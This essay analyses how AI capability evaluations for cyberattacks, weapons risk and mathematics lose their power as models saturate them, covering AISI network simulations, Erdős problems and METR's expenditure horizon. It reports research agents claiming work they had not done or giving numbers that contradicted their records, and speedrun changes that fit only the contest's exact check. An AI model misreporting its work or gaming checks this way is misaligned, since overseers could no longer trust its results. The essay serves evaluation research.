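Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at first failed to complete Cooling Tower, an AISI test that simulates a network with industrial control equipment. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI warned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that come first. A newer version of the same model later completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

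AISI also capped each attempt in these simulations at 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit. A model that failed might therefore have succeeded with more tokens, which a well-funded attacker could afford.

Similar doubts apply to Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.1 does not meet CB-2. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably falls short. But it says the conclusion depends mostly on a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, who judged that the model lacked strategic judgement and expert-level ideas. Only three of them assessed chemical weapons.

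In one automated test of RNA sequence design, people worked for up to two or three hours, while the model had one million tokens and up to two hours of tool use. The review estimates, from token prices and researchers' pay, that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. It recommends that Anthropic show how the score changes with a larger budget. If the score stopped rising well before the limit, the model's failure would be much better evidence that it lacks the capability.

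### When a suite can no longer rule anything out

AISI's suite of self-contained hacking tasks is already near this point. The longest task would take a human expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt under the same limit, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

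AISI normally keeps the limit partly because success rates without it are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The limit makes models comparable over time, but the resulting horizons understate what an attacker with a larger computing budget could do with them.

Human times are least certain for the longest tasks. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of the suite, used experts' estimates for the rest, and has only a few timed attempts at the six longest tasks. Better timing would make the time scale more accurate, but the suite still couldn't measure higher levels of capability, because models already solve its longest tasks.

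METR's suite has the same problem. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was about 14.5 hours at the time, and METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed it to 8 or 20. Longer tasks would help, but Lee calculates that timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few programmers can leave their jobs for a month to do it.

Developers have responded by treating a capability as present, or possibly present, when their tests can't exclude it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on its own evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused internal work with the model where that work didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI said only later that Astra had reached the Critical level, as SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold*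 reported.

Anthropic took a similar approach to its threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. According to its Transparency Hub, Anthropic also released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with protections for a model with CB-1 capabilities.

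These precautions keep developers from treating a saturated test as a reason to do nothing, but they work only if the developer can put the next level's safeguards in place. If a policy required a developer to stop work on a model, the developer would be under strong pressure to find some other argument for ruling out the capability, and expert judgement is harder for outsiders to check than a failed test.

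### Turning Cybench results into risk estimates

A score can also be one input to an estimate of risk instead of a yes-or-no decision. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts to estimate how much a model would help a criminal group attack a large American company. They divided the attack into six components and studied one, the development and deployment of malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without a language model at 25%.

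Murray and colleagues picked five Cybench tasks with first solve times from 7 minutes to 5 hours 30 minutes. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if this were the hardest task the model could solve. Each expert had 15 minutes per task to make an estimate, discuss it in one of two groups, and revise it.

The experts' estimates suggested a 30 to 35% chance of success for the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and a 40 to 65% chance for a model that could solve nearly all of Cybench. But only seven experts completed the exercise, and Murray and colleagues excluded two of them for misunderstanding the question. Some participants also felt that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty encouraged them to raise their estimate each time.

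The two groups interpreted the same evidence differently. For the fourth task, which had taken the first human team 244 minutes, the three remaining experts in Group A settled on 55 to 60%, while both experts in Group B settled on 33%. Relative to the 25% baseline, Group A expected the model to help about four times as much as Group B did.

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve such tasks would help them greatly. Group B thought that real malware development was messier than isolated challenges and that few criminals could use a model effectively. One Group B expert said they could not solve the fourth challenge in four hours, but raised the estimate by only eight points.

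Murray and colleagues concluded that building more hacking challenges of this kind won't help. They recommended measuring the real steps of an attack more directly, for example by comparing people who use a model with people who don't. That would address the dispute between the groups, who agreed that the model could solve the task but disagreed about what that implied.

Harder challenges would still solve another problem, which is that the study's method stops working when a model solves every task in Cybench. The experts assumed they knew the hardest task the model could solve, but nobody knows what that is for such a model. An estimate of 40 to 65% then applies to a model that can just manage the fifth task, and the risk from a much stronger model could be higher. The experts never considered a model that could solve tasks no team had solved.

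The later *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) similarly links scores to risk by converting an overall Cybench score into a point on the difficulty scale. In one calculation, it counts five tasks missing from a model's results as failures, which gives a score of 20 out of 42, or 48%. It then assumes the model can solve the easiest 48% of tasks, ranked by first solve time.

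The study calls its treatment of the missing tasks conservative, but that treatment lowers the estimate of risk. If the model would have solved all five, its score would be 60%. For safety, the cautious choice is to calculate the risk both ways and report the range. Ranking tasks by first solve time also hides the model's unusual strengths, because a model that solves a few very hard tasks and fails some easy ones gets the same place on the scale as one that solves only the easy ones.

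### AISI's 32-step network attack

Some evaluators now test whole attacks instead of separate skills. AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10.

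AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours for the attack, but in its two announcements it neither explains how it reached this figure nor reports a timed human attempt. For the hacking suite, it does state what share of the tasks it timed. If the 20-hour estimate is about as accurate as METR's estimates, 80% of which were within a factor of four, the true time could easily be anywhere from 5 to 80 hours. This uncertainty affects only the claim about human time, because AISI observed directly whether the models completed the network.

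A long attack can also reveal differences between systems that a saturated suite of short tasks would hide. If every step of a 32-step attack had the same chance $p$ of success, and one failure ended the attempt, the chance of finishing would be $p^{32}$. A 30% chance of finishing would require a 96.3% success rate per step, and a 60% chance would require 98.4%. Those two rates would look almost the same on a suite of separate tasks. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often retry, but small gains in reliability can still make a large difference over a whole attack.

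AISI concluded from the first successful attempts that the model can autonomously attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access. The simulation had no active defenders, lacked common security tools and imposed no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. OpenAI's Critical level requires success against hardened targets, so finishing The Last Ones doesn't show that a model has reached that level. Agents have also broken into live systems in 2026, which is evidence that a simulation can't provide.

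Before any model finished The Last Ones, a developer could argue that a system unable to take over an undefended network was unlikely to take over a defended one. Developers can no longer argue this about the models that have finished it. AISI plans simulations with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders. If human experts can complete such a simulation and a well-run model with a large budget can't, the model's failure would again be good evidence that it falls short of the Critical level.

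## Can capability be tested on problems no human has solved?

A benchmark can include a problem that nobody has solved if its builder can check an answer without already knowing one. For example, nobody can currently find the two prime factors of a well-chosen 600-digit number, but a computer can check two proposed factors by multiplying them in a fraction of a second. Such a test can measure capability beyond that of the human testers. Failures are hard to interpret, though, because the problem may have no solution, or none that anyone could reach within the budget.

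### What can be checked without an answer key

Capability can be tested on problems no human has solved if the answers can be checked without a known solution. A program can check every step of a mathematical proof if someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean. In an optimisation task, an evaluator can run a program and time it without knowing the fastest possible time. Developers can confirm a software flaw if they can reproduce the fault.

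Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that most open problems in mathematics ask for a proof of a general statement, not for an object that a program can test, such as a graph or a polynomial. Epoch AI's earlier set of 50 problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, includes only problems that ask for such an object, and each has its own checking program. These programs can confirm that an object works, but not that no such object exists. Epoch AI estimates that 10 to 40% of the problems are unsolvable, which would put the highest possible score between 60% and 90%. In July 2026, it removed two problems because their checking programs might have missed correct solutions.

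When the threshold for a dangerous capability requires novelty, the capability is usually harder to check. Nobody can safely build a new biological weapon to find out whether a model's design works, so evaluators have to rely on expert opinion. They can test a new plan for attacking a computer network in a simulation, but AISI says experts build its simulated networks, with the vulnerabilities arranged in sequence. Success there doesn't show that the plan would work on a real network.

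When no program can score the result, experts can write down in advance what a good answer must contain. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collected 15 unpublished research directions from ten scientists, along with the conditions that a paper on each would have to meet. Each of nine AI agents wrote a paper on every direction, and an AI judge checked the 135 papers. None met all the conditions, and 114 failed on honesty, most often because the agent claimed work it hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

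The honesty failures are informative because an agent can report honestly whatever the answer to the scientific question is. The overall result of zero is harder to interpret because no person has written a paper that meets all the conditions either, and missing one is enough to fail. An agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 40 conditions would meet all of them only 13% of the time. The grading would be worth repeating with a judge from another developer, since the judge, GPT-6 Astra, also wrote the papers that passed the honesty check most often (11 of 15).

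### 68 open problems from Erdős

Thomas Bloom's website lists 1,217 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, of which 652 were unsolved in August 2026. For Epoch AI's benchmark, Bloom selected 68 that seemed especially difficult and interesting. He included a problem only if a human solution to it would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

The selection matters because "unsolved" is a poor measure of difficulty. A problem may be open because experts have failed for decades or because hardly anyone has tried. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, many of the Erdős problems that AI had already solved were obscure and required only simple changes to well-known methods.

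Each model had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access, but it could use mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. Because a disproof counts, a task can be solved even if its conjecture is false. A task is impossible only if neither the conjecture nor its negation follows from Lean's axioms.

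A program called Comparator checked each submission on a separate machine that the model couldn't alter. It required a proof of exactly the benchmark's statement, with no axioms beyond Lean's standard three, and rechecked every step. An incorrect proof is very unlikely to pass, but a correct proof is useful only if the Lean statement matches the original problem. Fifty of the statements came from a public collection, and AI wrote the other 18, which Bloom reviewed. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that errors may remain and that Epoch AI was seeking further expert review.

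A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, at a cost of $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. OpenAI hadn't yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so Epoch AI counted its spending at about half the true rate. Epoch AI later corrected the costs and excluded a third solution that had cost $405. But the model had seen the wrong remaining budget while it worked, and might have paced itself differently if the figure had been right.

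Epoch AI also ran GPT-6 Astra on the problems less systematically, with larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts, it solved five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

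Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of $n$ numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. GPT-6 Astra proved that no such fraction exists. The attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

### What a zero means on an open problem

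These results are strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra can solve some important open problems without human help. The other models' zeros are much weaker evidence of what those models can't do.

One reason is that a model may find an argument but fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI gives the example of an earlier Erdős problem that an OpenAI model solved in an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a result missing from Lean's library.

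Results also depend on budget and luck. Every unsuccessful attempt in the benchmark run ended when the money ran out. GPT-6 Astra solved problems 548 and 571 in one of three attempts each, and a model with a one-in-three chance of solving a problem will fail three times in a row 30% of the time. Epoch AI made 172 unsuccessful attempts at 56 of the other problems, about three per problem, so the model may be able to solve some of those too.

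The test is too hard, rather than too easy, to distinguish between some models. Four models scored zero, so we can't tell from their scores which of them is best at mathematics. A model with a 3% chance of solving each problem would still score zero about one time in eight.

A model's failure on an unsolved problem can become more informative once the problem is solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by October 29, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore failed on at least 17 solvable problems, although nobody has shown that all of them can be solved for $300. Its failures on the other 51 remain ambiguous.

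First Proof, another mathematics project, avoids this ambiguity by using problems that its contributors had solved but not published. A model that fails has therefore failed on a solvable problem, and it can't have memorised the answer. But the test is again limited to problems humans have solved, so it can't show whether a model can go beyond them. For seven of the ten problems in the second round, at least one of four AI systems produced a passing answer. Thirty referees had to grade the 39 submissions by hand.

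### Scores with no pass mark

Evaluators can also avoid a human ceiling by measuring how good a result is, instead of whether it passes. Each of RE-Bench's seven machine learning tasks has a continuous score. In one, an agent speeds up a program that trains a language model, and the score is the logarithm of the running time. In two others, it reduces a model's *loss*, a measure of prediction error, and the score is

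$$\log(\text{loss} - 1.5).$$

A lower loss is better. Reducing the loss from 2.5 to 2.0 improves the score as much as reducing it from 2.0 to 1.75, because each change halves the distance between the loss and 1.5. A model therefore gets credit for small improvements on an already good result, even if no person has achieved them.

Some RE-Bench scores can't exceed 100%. One is the percentage of 175 programming-contest problems solved. Another is the percentage of comparisons that a chatbot wins, with a language model as the judge.

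Kwa and colleagues reduce each score to a pass or a fail to calculate time horizons, which discards much of this detail. A model that barely passes gets the same credit as one that far exceeds the passing score. In a review of capability measures, METR (2026) describes the alternative of finding how long people would need to match the model's score. This requires human scores after many different lengths of time, and it stops working when the model outperforms every person tested.

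METR's *expenditure horizon* instead compares what people and models achieve with the same amount of money. If $s_A(x)$ is the improvement a model makes with $x$ dollars, and $s_H(x)$ is the improvement people make, the horizon is

$$\sup\{x \ge 0 : s_A(x) \ge s_H(x)\},$$

which is the largest budget at which the model does at least as well as people. Models usually find some easy improvements quickly and then slow down, so they tend to be ahead on small budgets and behind on large ones.

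METR (2026) tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. Two leading contributors estimated that six of their improvements, which together gave a 9.8% speed-up, took about 140 hours. METR combined this with a language model's estimates for the other steps and settled on about 16 hours per 1% speed-up, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. This figure excludes the work behind any published research that the contributors used.

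METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizons were $0. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5% by the end of its run. At the rate METR estimated for human work, $10,000 would produce a speed-up of about 4%.

Gains this small can come from random measurement error alone. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants of the training program. If all of them were useless and each measurement had a typical random error of 0.3%, the best one would still look about 0.9% faster. METR therefore reran the apparent improvements more than 40 times, which eliminated the gains of the two weakest models.

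A real speed-up can still be of little use. Some of the models' changes, such as stopping training as soon as one check reached the contest's target, worked only because they fitted that exact target. The contest's maintainer would have accepted the changes that produced about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's.

The horizon also depends heavily on the estimated cost of human work.

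| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumption changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, and the ranking of the two models reverses at the lowest cost. The $14,400 figure is also more than METR planned to spend on a run, so using it seems to require assuming that the model would have found nothing further. The horizons are therefore better for showing that these models were far behind people on large budgets than for measuring the exact gap.

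If a model outperforms people at every budget, their performance curves never cross, so the horizon is undefined. METR notes that evaluators could then compare the costs of reaching the same result. If people need $10,000 and a model needs $500, the model is 20 times cheaper. This ratio has no fixed upper limit, but for results that people haven't achieved, evaluators have to guess what the human cost would have been.

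These measures work only for problems with a numerical goal, and the expenditure horizon also needs fairly steady progress and a record of human effort. The results cover models working alone. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR didn't test newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

### Searching for unknown software flaws

Finding unknown flaws in well-defended software is part of OpenAI's definition of a Critical cyber capability, and developers can test for this ability directly on real programs. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit such flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. Over 99% of the flaws it found were still unpatched, so Anthropic responsibly withheld the details, but this meant outsiders couldn't check most of the findings.

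The best confirmation that a flaw is real comes from the people who maintain the software. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws in Firefox 150, which it then fixed. That is more than ten times as many as Claude Opus 4.6 found in Firefox 148. A fix is good evidence that a flaw was real, but not that it was serious. According to Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026), the severity of the 271 flaws was not public, but 14 of the 22 flaws found by an earlier Claude Opus model were highly severe.

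Other totals include many unconfirmed findings. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims Mythos has found over ten thousand major security vulnerabilities* gives Anthropic's figures as 23,019 flaws, an estimated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. But Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a set of 27 findings in which 14 severity ratings were wrong, 13 of them too high. This sample is too small to correct the total, but it is a good reason to treat unchecked ratings as provisional.

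The British government has also used AI to look for flaws in its own systems. AISI tested its research platform with an AI review of source code, an autonomous agent, and a security researcher working with AI. An organisation that tests its own systems can check directly whether an attack worked. Teams found over 400 flaws in a series of government hackathons, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*. One team added a stage to confirm that its findings were viable. The best results came from models with narrow roles in a larger process, so the total doesn't measure what a model can do alone.

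None of these totals shows what share of the existing flaws the models found. The 271 flaws in Firefox could be most of those present or a small fraction. One way to estimate the total is to run two independent searches and count the overlap. If they find $n_1$ and $n_2$ flaws, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

For example, if two searches find 100 and 80 flaws and share 20, the estimated total is 400, of which 240 remain undiscovered. But two language models probably find many of the same easy flaws, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The estimate also misses flaws that neither model could ever find, just as reweighting can't restore tasks that had no chance of passing a filter.

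Evaluators can still compare models on the same software without knowing how many flaws it contains. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* describes a test on about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs that graded results on a five-level severity scale. Claude Opus 4.6 reached level three once and never higher, while Mythos Preview reached level five on ten targets. If both had similar budgets, this is good evidence that Mythos Preview is more capable, even though most entry points may contain no flaws.

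A failed search is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, but an evaluator can strengthen that evidence over time. If the evaluator keeps the exact version of the software that the model searched, it can later count the flaws that other people report in that version. A model that missed 35 of 40 such flaws has a clear weakness, but if nobody else finds any either, the failed search may not indicate one. Developers could also publish how many programs they searched, what they spent, and how many findings the maintainers rejected. Without those figures, announcements cover successes but not failures, a problem that the mathematician Terence Tao described for AI in mathematics, as Adamczewski and Bloom recount.

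### What a filtered suite could publish

Benchmark builders who keep only tasks with known solutions could make the effects of this filter much easier to judge by publishing the tasks it removed, or even just how many there were. For example, Kwa and colleagues wrote 71 very short tasks and dropped the five that more than one tester failed. If a model scores 60% on the remaining 66, its score on all 71 must be between 56% and 63%, so dropping the five can't have changed the result much.

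For larger suites, the counts of removed tasks should be broken down by reason for removal and estimated difficulty. The following invented example is for a suite that keeps 200 tasks that take under an hour and 40 that take longer.

| Reason for removal | Under an hour | Over an hour | Removed tasks that the best model solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment does not run | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Reference solution fails | 10 | 10 | 0 |
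| Reviewers found the instructions vague | 30 | 40 | 15 |
| No tester succeeded | 5 | 35 | 12 |

The suite kept 75% of the shorter tasks but only 30% of the longer ones. The best model solved 12 of the 40 tasks that every tester failed. If a review of the logs confirms that the model didn't cheat on those 12, at least 12 of the 40 were feasible, and filtering them out hid some of the model's ability. On vague tasks, though, a pass might come from a lucky guess about what the instructions meant.

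Builders should also publish how many testers tried each task, how many failed, how long they worked and why they stopped. One person giving up after an hour is much weaker evidence of difficulty than ten experts failing after a day each. Totals for a whole suite can be misleading. For example, the success rate for human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench is given as 51%, but elsewhere Kwa and colleagues count the same 286 successes against about 460 attempts at HCAST, a rate of 62%. The difference probably comes from the RE-Bench attempts, which had no pass mark, and counts for each task would show whether it does.

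Tasks that might be solvable, such as Terminal-Bench's certified-unsolved candidates, could go into a separate set. Benchmark builders should report results on this set separately, because averaging them into the main score would count any impossible tasks as failures. For example, a model might solve 98% of the confirmed tasks and 3 of 50 unconfirmed ones. If its successor also solves 98% of the confirmed tasks but 15 of the unconfirmed ones, it has probably improved in a way that the main score can't show. The 35 tasks the successor failed would not count as evidence that it lacks a capability.

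When someone solves an unconfirmed task, the builder can move it to the main set and record who solved it, when, and with what budget. Epoch AI already keeps such a record for the Erdős problems, separating solutions from its official runs, its other attempts, and outsiders. The dates also let evaluators exclude any problem whose solution appeared before a model's training data ended. For hacking and biology tests, developers could publish the counts and scores while keeping the tasks private.
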